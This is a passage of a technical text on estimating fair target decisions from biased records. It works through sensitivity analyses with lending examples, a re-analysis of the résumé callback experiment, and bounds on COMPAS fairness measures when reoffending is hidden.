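With assumptions 1 and 2 alone, group 0's records set the lower limit of each range and group 1's records set the upper limit. Adding the exclusion restriction narrows each range to a single value. An analyst who doubts that restriction can still report the ranges in the fourth row.

Mondal and Wang also study a second kind of auxiliary variable, which affects errors but not the truth. Their example is whether a survey is conducted in person or by phone, since people may answer more honestly in person. Race is such a variable in Zhang and colleagues' theorem because, under assumption 1, race does not affect Y* once V is fixed. But in Mondal and Wang's setting, a change in the variable that reduces one kind of error cannot increase the other. Here, moving from group 0 to group 1 removes wrongful refusals but adds undeserved approvals, so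 their bounds for this kind of variable do not apply.

A lender that doubts assumption 2 may be able to make it true. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) shows that checking only some records can turn errors in both directions into errors in one direction. In the first lending example, group 0 had 240 approvals and 760 refusals. If reviewers reconsidered the 240 approvals and reversed the undeserved ones, the only remaining errors would be wrongful refusals, and the 760 refusals would not need review. In group 1, reviewers would have to check the refusals instead.

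### Fitting the model to a file

The simplest estimator puts the observed approval rates into the formula for τ. In a finite file, however, the results can fall below zero or above one. A file also rarely has enough applicants at each combination of income and debts to calculate four rates. Zhang and colleagues instead use maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the recorded decisions most probable:

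1. Write τ₀, τ₁, α and β as polynomials in X, each passed through a logistic function that keeps it between 0 and 1.
2. Use the four equations to calculate each applicant's chance of a recorded approval.
3. Adjust the polynomials until the recorded approvals and refusals are as probable as possible.
4. Score new applicants with the fitted τ₀ or τ₁, depending on their Z.

Suppose the fitting procedure tries τ₀ = 0.4, τ₁ = 0.8 and α = 0.4. These values reproduce group 0's rates of 24% and 48% exactly. But they imply that the lender approved at least 40% of group 1 applicants with poor histories, because it never refuses deserving people in that group. The recorded rate is only 37%, so the procedure moves towards lower target rates. It does not need a fairness penalty, because τ does not depend on A.

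This is a *sieve* estimator, meaning the polynomials can become more complex as the number of records, n, grows. If the true functions have smoothness p and there are d continuous covariates, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−p/(2p + d)). When p = 2, halving the error takes eight times as many records with two covariates and 64 times as many with eight.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate θ = P(Y ≠ Y*), the share of all decisions that differ from the target:

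θ = E[(1 − A)τα + A(1 − τ)β].

The lender wrongly refuses 6% of one type of group 0 applicant and 12% of the other, and gives undeserved approvals to 7% of one type of group 1 applicant and 4% of the other. If the four types are equally common, the average of these rates is θ = 7.25%.

Putting the fitted functions directly into this formula can give unreliable confidence intervals, because errors in the four flexible functions carry over into the estimate of θ. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a correction based on an *influence function*, which describes how much each record affects the estimate. For each combination of A and Z, the correction compares the recorded decisions with the fitted approval rate and weights the difference by how strongly that rate affects θ. This removes the largest part of the error from imperfect fitting. The usual confidence interval is then valid in large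 samples if the fitted functions converge faster than n^(−1/4).

### A simulation in which the assumptions hold

Zhang and colleagues generated data that satisfied all three assumptions in the simulation mentioned earlier. For an applicant in the middle of the range on both covariates, their formulas imply that α and β are each about 43%, so the distortion is much greater than in the lending example. They compared the AUC of five methods over 1,000 simulated files.

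| Method, with 2,000 records | AUC for target label Y* | AUC for recorded label Y |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-variable method | 0.803 | 0.603 |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 0.789 | 0.671 |
| Standard model without A | 0.757 | 0.624 |
| Model constrained to have no average causal effect of A | 0.724 | 0.622 |
| Standard model with A | 0.604 | 0.768 |

Deleting A from the standard model raises its AUC for Y* from 0.604 to 0.757, which closes about three quarters of the gap to the new method. This works well here partly because Y* does not depend on A once V is fixed. Reweighting comes within 0.014 of the new method, and with 4,000 records the difference is 0.025.

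AUC depends only on how a method ranks applicants, so it does not show whether a fitted probability of 30% should have been 40%. Zhang and colleagues measured the error in their own method's fitted probabilities, which was small and fell as the number of records increased. Their 95% confidence intervals for θ contained the true value in 95.4% of simulations with 2,000 records and 96.1% with 4,000. These results show that the estimators work when the assumptions are true, but not how often the assumptions are true of real decisions.

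### Re-analysing the résumé experiment

As a real example, Zhang and colleagues used the callback experiment described earlier. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran it in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés and reported it in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Y is whether the employer called back, and Y* is whether the applicant deserved a callback. Z is résumé quality, which the experimenters had classified as high or low.

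They estimated θ at 0.0161, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0085 to 0.0236. The callback rates by name give almost the same answer without Z. Subtracting the equations for the two groups at any V gives

μ₁(V) − μ₀(V) = τα + (1 − τ)β.

The left side is the gap in callback rates. The right side is the share of applicants with Black-sounding names who were wrongly passed over plus the share of those with White-sounding names who got undeserved callbacks. Because the experimenters assigned names at random and in equal numbers, θ is the average of the two shares, which is half the callback gap. The gap was 0.0320, with an interval from 0.0168 to 0.0473, so the estimate of θ is 0.0160, with an interval from 0.0084 to 0.0237.

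Employers called back 235 applicants with White-sounding names and 157 with Black-sounding names. The difference of 78 is 1.6% of the 4,870 résumés. In this experiment, Z is used only to divide those 78 decisions between discrimination (α) and preferential treatment (β).

The figure still depends on errors running in only one direction within each group. Errors in the other direction would narrow the callback gap while adding to the wrong decisions, so half the gap would then be a minimum. One-sided error is also a strong assumption. For 83% of the advertisements, none of the study's applicants got a callback, so the assumption means that no applicant with a White-sounding name deserved one from any of those employers. Yet Bertrand and Mullainathan chose résumés to match each job's requirements. The employers may have had better applicants, but the data do not cover other applicants.

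Zhang and colleagues found that almost all their estimates of β were close to zero. Most estimates of α were too, but a cluster of about 100 to 200 applicants had values around 0.6. Nearly all of these applicants were seeking jobs as sales representatives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent contact with customers may create more opportunity for discrimination in such jobs.

The original study gives little support for this explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan divided the jobs into six categories, including sales representatives, and could not reject the hypothesis that the racial gap was the same in all of them. Among women, White-sounding names received 22% more callbacks in sales jobs and 60% more in administrative jobs. The gap was also no larger when an advertisement asked for communication skills. These comparisons use callback rates rather than α, and they could miss a small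 group of unusual jobs. Still, the cluster was found by searching across many covariates, so it needs to be confirmed in new data.

The cluster also accounts for only a small part of θ. Suppose it contains 200 résumés, half with Black-sounding names, and a fifth of the applicants deserved callbacks. An α of 0.6 would mean 12 wrongful refusals out of about 78 wrong decisions.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods' predictions, with each method selecting the same overall share of applicants as the employers had called. Among applicants with Black-sounding names whom the new method selected, the standard model rejected 65%, reweighting rejected 51%, and a model that ignored names rejected 34%. Zhang and colleagues say the other methods may be missing deserving applicants. That depends on whether the new method's selections are right, and there is no independent assessment of the applicants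 to check them against.

### Is résumé quality a suitable auxiliary variable?

Zhang and colleagues argue that résumé quality should not affect discrimination because the résumés did not show employers the quality classification. But employers could see the features it was based on, which Bertrand and Mullainathan list.

| Feature | Higher-quality résumés | Lower-quality résumés |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 92% | 3% |
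| Volunteering experience | 79% | 3% |
| Work while in school | 72% | 40% |
| Computer skills | 91% | 73% |
| Gap in employment | 34% | 56% |
| Average years of experience | 8.3 | 7.4 |

Controlling for these features creates a different problem. If X contained everything on the résumé, two applicants with the same X would deserve the same decision, so quality would add no information about Y*. But assumption 3 also requires quality to predict Y*. If X omits some features, quality can predict Y* through them, but employers can also see them and may respond to them differently depending on the applicant's name.

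Zhang and colleagues list most of the features in the table as covariates, but not the e-mail address, which almost perfectly matches the quality classification. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that an e-mail address raised the callback rate by about 3 percentage points for White-sounding names and had no effect for Black-sounding names, with standard errors of about 1 point. They caution that the address may stand in for other features that led them to classify a résumé as high quality. Either way, the part of Z that remains after adjusting for X seems to include something that employers noticed.

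### Putting the callback rates into the formula

Bertrand and Mullainathan report callback rates by name and quality, so anyone can apply the formula directly. They also used a third of the résumés to learn which features predicted callbacks, then ranked the rest accordingly to get a second measure of quality. The table gives the results for both measures, with the lending example for comparison.

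| | Lending example | Original quality classification | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 (Black-sounding names), low Z | 24% | 6.19% | 5.37% |
| Group 0 (Black-sounding names), high Z | 48% | 6.70% | 8.60% |
| Group 1 (White-sounding names), low Z | 37% | 8.50% | 7.18% |
| Group 1 (White-sounding names), high Z | 64% | 10.79% | 13.60% |
| Target rate τ₀ | 30% | 23% | 10% |
| Target rate τ₁ | 60% | 25% | 17% |
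| Discrimination α | 20% | 73% | 48% |
| Preferential treatment β | 10% | −19% | −3% |

A probability cannot be negative, so neither set of callback rates fits the model exactly. Both pass the checks that Zhang and colleagues list but fail the ratio test, because higher quality multiplied the callback rate by 1.27 for White-sounding names but by 1.08 for Black-sounding names. With predicted quality, the ratios were 1.89 and 1.60, respectively.

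Sampling error could explain this. The difference between 1.27 and 1.08 is about 0.8 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, so the data are compatible with a β of zero or somewhat above. The estimates are also very unstable. Employers called back 82 of the 1,223 applicants with high-quality résumés and Black-sounding names. If they had called back 97, β would have been about zero and α would have fallen from 73% to 24%. For Black-sounding names, the callback rates at the two quality levels differ by half a percentage point, and the formula extends a line through those two points to 0% and 100%. Cutting the standard error of the ratio comparison to a quarter would take about 78,000 résumés.

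Omitted covariates could also explain it, because the theorem applies separately at each value of X, but the table pools all the jobs. Suppose half of the advertisements are for sales jobs, where employers refuse half of the deserving applicants with Black-sounding names. In other jobs, employers refuse no deserving applicants, and no employer in any job favours White-sounding names. In sales, 10% of low-quality and 20% of high-quality applicants deserve callbacks, compared with 10% and 12% elsewhere. The pooled callback rates are then 7.5% and 11% for Black-sounding names, and 10% and 16% for White-sounding names. The formula gives a β of −3%, although β is zero in every job. It also gives an α of 40%, although employers wrongly refused only 25% of the deserving low-quality applicants and 31% of the deserving high-quality ones with Black-sounding names.

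A third explanation is that quality itself affected the errors, which would violate assumption 3. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that employers seem to pay less attention to the credentials on résumés with Black-sounding names, or to discount them more. If the callbacks for White-sounding names were all correct, employers wrongly passed over 27% of the deserving low-quality applicants with Black-sounding names and 38% of the deserving high-quality ones.

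Unequal returns to quality can also arise if the qualities that a résumé does not show vary more in one group than in the other, even when the two groups' résumés are identical. The same credential can then change the groups' callback rates by different amounts, and the callback gap can overstate or understate discrimination. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this criticism, and Neumark (2010), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, uses differences in applicants' characteristics to correct for the problem. Zhang and colleagues use a difference of the same kind, résumé quality, to estimate α, so the two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same unequal returns.

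The likelihood method cannot produce a negative β because it keeps all four functions between 0 and 1. Applied to the pooled callback rates, it would set β to zero and α to about one third. Zhang and colleagues' covariate-adjusted estimates of β may be near zero because employers rarely gave White-sounding names undeserved callbacks, or because the method could not go any lower.

If β really is zero, then under the theorem's assumptions every callback decision about a résumé with a White-sounding name is correct. Training a model only on those 2,435 résumés would then be a simpler way to estimate the target, τ(V), because it wouldn't require résumé quality as an auxiliary variable.

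## How the recovered decision moves when its assumptions fail

The lender's file gave target rates of 30% for applicants with poor payment histories and 60% for those with good ones, but only if three assumptions held exactly. Zhang and colleagues also work out how these rates change when an assumption fails by a stated amount. They replace each assumption with a pair of sensitivity parameters, and setting both to zero restores the assumption. Once the analyst chooses values for the parameters, the target rates again have a single solution.

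The calculations below reuse the lender's four recorded approval rates. In group 0, the rates are 24% for poor histories (μ₀₀) and 48% for good histories (μ₀₁). In group 1, they are 37% for poor histories (μ₁₀) and 64% for good histories (μ₁₁). As before, D = μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁) = 0.216.

### When the groups deserve different rates

Suppose that applicants with the same file do not deserve approval equally often in the two groups. Let κ_z be group 1's target rate minus group 0's among applicants with payment history z. Extra support for group 0 therefore makes κ negative. If the other two assumptions hold, group 0's target rates are

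τ₀_z = μ₀_z [μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ + κ₀(1 − μ₁₁) − κ₁(1 − μ₁₀)] / D,

and group 1's are τ₁_z = τ₀_z + κ_z.

With κ = −0.1 at both levels of Z, the bracket rises from 0.27 to 0.297. The target rates become 33% and 66% in group 0, and 23% and 56% in group 1. More of the lender's past decisions then count as wrong. The rate of wrongful refusals in group 0 (α) rises from 20% to 27%, and the rate of undeserved approvals in group 1 (β) rises from 10% to 18%.

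When κ is the same at both levels, the formula multiplies group 0's original rates by 1 − κ. The records also limit κ to at most 0.1. At that value, group 1's target rates equal its recorded rates of 37% and 64%, so β is zero. Any larger κ would make β negative.

Uneven support can lower the target rates of both groups, including the one it is meant to favour. Suppose the lender wants to favour group 0 only among applicants with poor histories, so κ₀ = −0.1 and κ₁ = 0. Group 0's target rate for poor histories then falls from 30% to 26%, and group 1's falls to 16%. Both groups' rates for good histories become 52%. This happens because the analyst has fixed only the gap between the groups, and the records determine the level. Group 0's recorded rate doubles with a good history, so its target rate must double too, and a ten-point gap for poor histories is then possible only if both groups' rates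 fall. A lender that wants to add ten points to an otherwise equal standard should recover the equal rates with κ = 0 and add the support afterwards.

A nonzero κ can come from measurement error rather than a policy. In the music course described earlier, the entry test measured aptitude less accurately for women, so κ would be about −0.09 among students who failed the test and close to zero among those who passed. An analyst who saw only the entry test would not know these values.

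### When errors also run the other way

Let δ₀ be the share of undeserving group 0 applicants whom the lender approved, and δ₁ the share of deserving group 1 applicants whom it refused. The one-sided assumption sets both to zero. For other values,

τ_z = (μ₀_z − δ₀)(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) / [D − δ₀(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) − δ₁(μ₀₁ − μ₀₀)],

provided that α + δ₀ and β + δ₁ are both below 1. With δ₀ = 0.05 and δ₁ = 0, the target rates fall from 30% and 60% to 25.3% and 57.3%.

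On the line that plots group 1's approval rate against group 0's, the original assumptions put the lower point, where nobody deserves a loan, at a group 0 rate of 0%, and the upper point, where everybody does, at 80%. A recorded rate of 24% is 30% of the way between them. If the lender approved 5% of group 0's undeserving applicants, the lower point moves to 5%, and 24% is then (24 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 25.3%, of the way. The upper point doesn't move, so α is still 20%, but β, which is group 1's rate at the lower point, rises from 10% to 15.6%.

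Zhang and colleagues give an approximation for small δ. If T_z is the rate that an analyst gets by assuming one-sided errors, then

T_z − τ_z ≈ δ₀(1 − τ_z)/(1 − α) − δ₁τ_z/(1 − β).

Putting the original estimates into the right-hand side predicts target rates of 25.6% and 57.5%, close to the exact answers. The two kinds of error partly cancel because of the minus sign. When δ₀ and δ₁ are both 0.05, the exact rates are 26.9% and 60.9%.

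A yes-or-no decision can stay the same even when errors in the assumptions change the probability behind it. If the lender approves applicants who are more likely than not to deserve a loan, applicants with good histories in the example qualify until δ₀ reaches 16%, the breakdown value for that decision when δ₁ is zero.

Mondal and Wang derive bounds for an analyst who cannot name a value for δ₀ but is willing to set a ceiling on it. Suppose the lender approved at most 5% of group 0's undeserving applicants and refused at most 30% of its deserving ones, and payment history affected neither rate. From group 0's records alone, the target rate is then between 20% and 34% for poor histories and between 45% and 69% for good ones. A ceiling on wrongful refusals above 52% would add nothing, because the recorded rate of 48% already implies it. Adding group 1's records, and letting δ₀ and δ₁ each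 range from 0 to 5%, narrows the ranges to 25–32% and 57–64%. These narrower ranges again depend on the two groups having equal target rates.

### When the auxiliary variable affects the errors

If the exclusion restriction fails, the error rates depend on payment history. Let α₀ and α₁ now be the shares of deserving group 0 applicants refused with poor and good histories, and define β₀ and β₁ similarly for undeserved approvals in group 1. The sensitivity parameters are

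ζ₀ = (1 − α₁)/(1 − α₀) − 1 and ζ₁ = (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₀) − 1.

A ζ₀ of 0.1 means that a deserving group 0 applicant is 10% more likely to be approved with a good history than with a poor one. The corrected formula is

τ_z = (1 + ζ₀)^(1−z) μ₀_z [μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ + ζ₁(1 − μ₁₀)] / [(1 + ζ₁)μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − (1 + ζ₀)μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁)].

With ζ₀ = 0.1 and ζ₁ = 0, the target rates rise to 34.4% for poor histories and 62.5% for good ones, and β would be 4%. Group 0's recorded rate still doubles with a good history, but part of that increase now comes from underwriters refusing fewer deserving applicants. They would have refused 30% of deserving group 0 applicants with poor histories and 23% of those with good ones. The target rate therefore rises by a factor of only 2/1.1, or 1.82, with a good history.

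If ζ₁ is zero, the records allow ζ₀ to be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.16, because values outside that range make an error rate negative. If both parameters are free, the target rates can be anywhere from 24% to 37% and from 48% to 64%. The other two assumptions gave the same ranges without the exclusion restriction.

How much harm a given ζ₀ does depends on how well Z predicts the target. For small violations, the target rate for poor histories changes by about

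ζ₀ × τ₀τ₁(1 − τ₀)/(τ₁ − τ₀).

In the lending example, a ζ₀ of 0.01 moves that rate by 0.4 percentage points. If the target rate for good histories were 40% instead of 60%, the same ζ₀ would move it twice as much. The approximation for δ has no such denominator, so a weak auxiliary variable mainly makes the method more sensitive to violations of the exclusion restriction.

Résumé quality is a weak auxiliary variable of this kind. The original formula gave a target rate of 23% for low-quality résumés when applied to the pooled callback rates of Bertrand and Mullainathan, and a ζ₀ of 0.01 raises it to 26%. The actual violation may be much larger. If no applicant with a White-sounding name got an undeserved callback, the same data imply a ζ₀ of about −0.15 with either measure of quality. The target rates then fall from 23% to 8.5% and from 25% to 10.8%.

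Violations can also hide one another, as the last row of this table shows.

| Violation in the lending example | Target rate, poor history | Target rate, good history | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 60.0% | 20% | 10% |
| κ = −0.1 at both levels | 33.0% (group 1: 23.0%) | 66.0% (group 1: 56.0%) | 27% | 18% |
| δ₀ = 0.05 | 25.3% | 57.3% | 20% | 16% |
| δ₁ = 0.05 | 31.8% | 63.5% | 24% | 10% |
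| ζ₀ = 0.1 | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30% poor, 23% good | 4% |
| δ₀ = 0.05 and ζ₀ = 0.1 | 29.1% | 59.5% | 30% poor, 23% good | 11% |

With two assumptions broken at once, the target rates are within a percentage point of the original answer, although α for poor histories is 50% larger. The two violations largely offset each other, which an analyst who varies one parameter at a time would miss. Two violations can also shift the result in the same direction and together overturn a conclusion that survives either alone.

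### Why a larger file can make the intervals worse

Zhang and colleagues tested the one-sided assumption by simulation. They set δ₀ and δ₁ to the same value δ, generated 1,000 files for each setting, and estimated θ, the share of decisions that differ from the target, as though δ were zero. The table shows how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true θ.

| Records per file | δ = 0 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
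|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95.4% | 93.8% | 85.1% |
| 4,000 | 96.1% | 91.4% | 83.6% |

When δ is above zero, coverage (how often the interval contains the true value) is lower for the larger files. More records narrow the interval around the wrong value, because they do not remove the error from a false assumption. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) gives the general rule that coverage falls as the sample grows unless the bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of observations.

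Surveys of Covid vaccination in the United States had the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared three surveys with official figures. The smallest survey was smaller than the others by an order of magnitude, but its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The much larger Delphi-Facebook survey had very narrow intervals, and its estimates had essentially no chance of being close to the truth.

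Chance could explain the simulated drop in coverage from 85.1% to 83.6%, because with 1,000 files per setting, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 or 1.2 percentage points. The drop from 93.8% to 91.4% is harder to attribute to chance because it is about twice its standard error. If the bias were fixed, doubling the file size should have raised it from about 0.9 to 1.3 standard errors and cut coverage from 85.1% to about 75%. Coverage may have fallen only to 83.6% because some of the bias in the smaller files came from imperfect fitting, which improves with more data.

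Rankings were more stable than intervals. With 2,000 records, the method's AUC for the target label fell from 0.803 at δ = 0 to 0.776 at δ = 0.1. That was still higher than the 0.767 for Jiang and Nachum's reweighting and the 0.744 for a standard model without A. This fits the approximation above. If α is the same for everyone and δ₁ is zero, undeserved approvals in group 0 raise low target rates more than high ones but leave their order unchanged. A lender that only needs to pick the strongest applicants can therefore tolerate a larger δ₀ than one that wants to report how many decisions were wrong.

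### Testing the claim of robustness on the résumé data

Zhang and colleagues report that their predictions for the résumé experiment and their estimate of θ are relatively insensitive to mild or moderate violations, though severe ones can change them substantially. For θ, anyone can check what this means by adding errors in the other direction to the earlier equation for the callback gap:

μ₁(V) − μ₀(V) = τα + (1 − τ)β − (1 − τ)δ₀ − τδ₁.

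The last two terms are new. They narrow the gap, but θ counts every error, so averaging over the two randomly named, equally large sets of résumés gives

θ = half the callback gap + the average of (1 − τ)δ₀ + τδ₁.

If employers called back 1% of the undeserving applicants with Black-sounding names, θ would rise from half the gap, 0.016, to about 0.025. The new value barely depends on τ, because with δ₀ = 0.01 and no other violation, the average target rate must lie between 5.5% and 9.65%. Zhang and colleagues do not report this value or the others in the table below, which are calculated from their formulas and the published callback rates.

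| Violation in the résumé experiment | Share of decisions that were wrong (θ) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| κ = −0.01 at every V | 2.1% |
| δ₀ = 0.01 | 2.5% |
| δ₁ = 0.01 | 1.7% |
| Any ζ₀ or ζ₁ | 1.6% |

A failure of the exclusion restriction cannot change θ, however badly it distorts τ, α and β, because résumé quality plays no part in the callback gap. But θ is sensitive to δ₀. A δ₀ of 0.01 raises θ by more than half, to above 0.0236, the top of the reported 95% interval. If δ₀ were 0.01, intervals calculated this way would contain the true θ only about a third of the time, and less than 1% of the time with four times as many résumés.

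### What "mild" means when favourable decisions are rare

The parameter δ₀ is the share of undeserving applicants in group 0 who were approved anyway. In the résumé experiment, the method classifies nearly all applicants as undeserving, so a δ₀ of 0.01 represents about 22 people, or 14% of the 157 applicants with Black-sounding names who got callbacks. In the lending example, a similar effect requires a δ₀ of 0.05, which makes 16% of group 0's approvals undeserved among applicants with poor histories. In the simulation, 0.05 was a mild violation because about half of all applicants deserved approval. In the résumé data, it would mean that at least 70% of the callbacks for Black-sounding names were undeserved, and a δ₀ of 0.1 is impossible because it exceeds the group's callback rate of 6.45%.

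The same arithmetic applies to rare diseases in epidemiology. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, consider a disease that affects 10% of patients. If the records capture 70% of cases and wrongly list 10% of healthy patients, the recorded rate is 16%, and more than half of the listed patients are healthy. In an example from *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies*, a test detects every case but wrongly flags 13% of healthy animals, so a true rate of 0.10 new cases per unit of time appears as 0.22.

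It is therefore safer to judge a violation by the share of favourable decisions that were undeserved, δ₀(1 − τ)/μ₀. For the résumés, θ stays inside its reported interval only if no more than about 18 of the 157 callbacks were undeserved (a δ₀ of about 0.008). Wrongful refusals in group 1 matter much less here, because δ₁ applies only to the few applicants who deserve a callback. If most applicants deserved one, wrongful refusals would matter more than undeserved callbacks.

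It is hard to tell from the experiment whether δ₀ is below 0.008. Zhang and colleagues defend the one-sided assumption by noting that Bertrand and Mullainathan found no evidence of reverse discrimination. In the experiment, 111 advertisements led to more callbacks for White-sounding names and 46 to more for Black-sounding names, and Bertrand and Mullainathan rejected the hypothesis that the two outcomes were equally likely. This result establishes the direction of the average difference, but the one-sided assumption requires that none of the 46 employers made a mistake in the other direction.

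The estimate depends on those employers. The 111 advertisements produced 130 more callbacks for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones, and the 46 produced 52 more for Black-sounding names. The method's estimate of 78 wrong decisions is the difference between these two numbers. If every extra callback reflected an error, either an undeserved callback or a wrongful refusal of someone else, the number of wrong decisions would be their sum, 182, and θ would be 3.7%. Some of the 52 were surely legitimate, since the résumés sent to an employer differed in more than their names. But 22 undeserved callbacks among them would be enough to bring δ₀ to 0.01.

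## Bounds on fairness measures when the true outcome is hidden

An auditor checking a court's risk score often knows only each defendant's group, the score's prediction and whether the police arrested the defendant again. Without an auxiliary variable, the auditor cannot solve for the true outcome as the lender did. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) showed that the auditor can still calculate how far the true error rates could be from the recorded ones, given a limit on how many reoffenders the police missed. Fawkes and colleagues later used software to calculate such bounds under many other assumptions.

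### Adding hidden reoffenders to the table

Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which covers 2,454 White and 3,696 Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Here, a label of 1 is adverse. Y = 1 means that the police arrested the defendant again within two years, and Y* = 1 means that the defendant reoffended. Ŷ = 1 means that COMPAS gave the defendant a score of 5 or more out of 10, which we call "high risk". White defendants are the advantaged group, A = 1.

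Fogliato and colleagues assume that there are no false arrests, so everyone who was arrested again did reoffend. The only errors are *hidden reoffenders*, people who committed a new offence without being caught. Let h = h₀ + h₁ be their share of the whole group, where h₀ is the share who are hidden reoffenders rated low risk by COMPAS and h₁ is the share who are hidden reoffenders rated high risk. The α of earlier sections is instead a share of the people with target label 1. Correcting the outcomes of hidden reoffenders moves them from the "no" row to the "yes" row but keeps them in the same column.

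| Per 1,000 White defendants | Rated low risk | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest (Y = 0) | 464 | 142 |
| New arrest (Y = 1) | 188 | 206 |
| Did not reoffend (Y* = 0) | 464 − 1,000h₀ | 142 − 1,000h₁ |
| Reoffended (Y* = 1) | 188 + 1,000h₀ | 206 + 1,000h₁ |

The records therefore show a rearrest rate of 39.4%, a false positive rate of 142/606 = 23%, a false negative rate of 188/394 = 48% and a positive predictive value of 206/348 = 59%. Write p₀₁ for the share of the group with Y = 0 and Ŷ = 1, and similarly for the other three cells. The true measures are

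FPR* = (p₀₁ − h₁)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − h),

FNR* = (p₁₀ + h₀)/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + h),

PPV* = (p₁₁ + h₁)/(p₀₁ + p₁₁).

Once h is fixed, so are the denominators. Each measure then reaches its limits when all the hidden reoffenders are in one column, which gives

(p₀₁ − h)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − h) ≤ FPR* ≤ p₀₁/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − h),

p₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + h) ≤ FNR* ≤ (p₁₀ + h)/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + h),

PPV ≤ PPV* ≤ (p₁₁ + h)/(p₀₁ + p₁₁).

These bounds hold as long as h is no larger than either p₀₀ or p₀₁, so that all the hidden reoffenders could fall in either column. They are also *sharp*, meaning that every value between the limits is consistent with the records.

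The recorded rearrest rate is 51.4% for Black defendants, 12 percentage points higher than for White defendants. If h is 0.12 for White defendants and the records of Black defendants are correct, the two groups reoffend at the same rate. In that case, 23% of White reoffenders (120 of every 514) would not have been rearrested.

| Who the 120 hidden reoffenders are | Rated high risk | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predictive value |
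|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rated low risk | 0 | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| A random sample of people with no new arrest | 28 | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| A random sample of all reoffenders | 63 | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All rated high risk | 120 | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| *White defendants, as recorded* | – | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| *Black defendants, as recorded* | – | 45% | 28% | 63% |

### Equal offending does not close the gaps

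ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased, because its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants and its false negative rate much higher for White ones. Critics replied that its predictive values were similar for the two groups, and that unequal error rates follow from unequal rates of rearrest. This reply suggests that the gaps would disappear if the groups actually offended equally often.

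Fogliato and colleagues found that for most ways of allocating the hidden reoffenders, the disparities are larger than recorded. The gap in false positive rates widens if COMPAS rated more than 28 of the 120 hidden reoffenders high risk. The gap in false negative rates widens if it rated fewer than 63 high risk, so both gaps widen between those numbers. The predictive values are equal if it rated 13 high risk. If it rated more than 13 high risk, a high-risk rating is a stronger sign of reoffending for White defendants than for Black defendants.

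No allocation narrows both error-rate gaps. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if COMPAS flagged less than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, its recorded false positive rate. The gap in false negative rates narrows only if COMPAS missed less than 48% of them, its recorded false negative rate. COMPAS either flagged or missed each hidden reoffender, so the two shares add up to 100%, but meeting both conditions would require them to add up to less than 71%. The same argument works for any value of h, and for any score that flags people with a new arrest more often than people without one.

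It is also true that no allocation can close either error-rate gap at h = 0.12. The White false positive rate is at most 29%, far below the Black rate of 45%, and the White false negative rate is at least 37%, above the Black rate of 28%. The gaps remain because COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants high risk but only 35% of White ones, and these shares do not depend on arrests. If the groups offended equally often and COMPAS had the same error rates for both, it would have rated the same share of each high risk.

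The breakdown values differ widely. Hidden reoffenders could reverse the order of the predictive values if they made up 1.3% of White defendants, or about 33 people. To close the gap in false positive rates, they would have to make up 29%, all of them rated low risk. The gap in false negative rates has no breakdown value, because even if every White defendant whom COMPAS rated high risk had reoffended, it would still have rated 188 of 536 White reoffenders, or 35%, low risk.

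If the groups did offend equally often, heavier policing could be one reason for the unequal ratings, because it gives people longer arrest records, which raise their scores. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) illustrates this with a calculation in which 3% of each group are future offenders, and the tool treats those offenders identically in both groups. Heavier policing makes risk factors more common among the other 97% of one group. As a result, the tool's predictive value is above 50% in the less-policed group and 11% in the more-policed one.

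In 2020, Fogliato and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the COMPAS data. For an ordinary logistic regression, no allocation with h up to 0.2 could equalise the error rates. For two methods that aim for equal error rates, parity became possible once h exceeded 0.08. One of them, trained for equal opportunity, came close to parity on all three measures when h was 0.12 and a third of the hidden reoffenders were rated high risk. This fits the earlier result that a constraint on true positive rates can still hold when positive labels are missing, but it comes from a single favourable allocation.

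### AUC and calibration

The makers of COMPAS also defended it by arguing that its AUC is about the same for both groups. The AUC is around 0.69 on the recorded labels. Fogliato and colleagues bounded the true AUC for White defendants by assuming that, among those with no new arrest, the hidden reoffenders had either the lowest or the highest scores. The true AUC can be between 0.63 and 0.76 if h is 0.05, and between 0.51, barely better than guessing, and 0.84 if h is 0.12.

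Most of this width comes from not knowing whom the police missed. If they missed a random sample of White reoffenders, the AUC has a single value, given by

AUC = (1 − ρ) × AUC* + ρ/2,

where ρ is the share of people with no new arrest who did reoffend. In that share of comparisons, the supposed non-reoffender is really another reoffender, so the score ranks the pair correctly only half the time. With h = 0.12, ρ is 20% and the true AUC is about 0.74.

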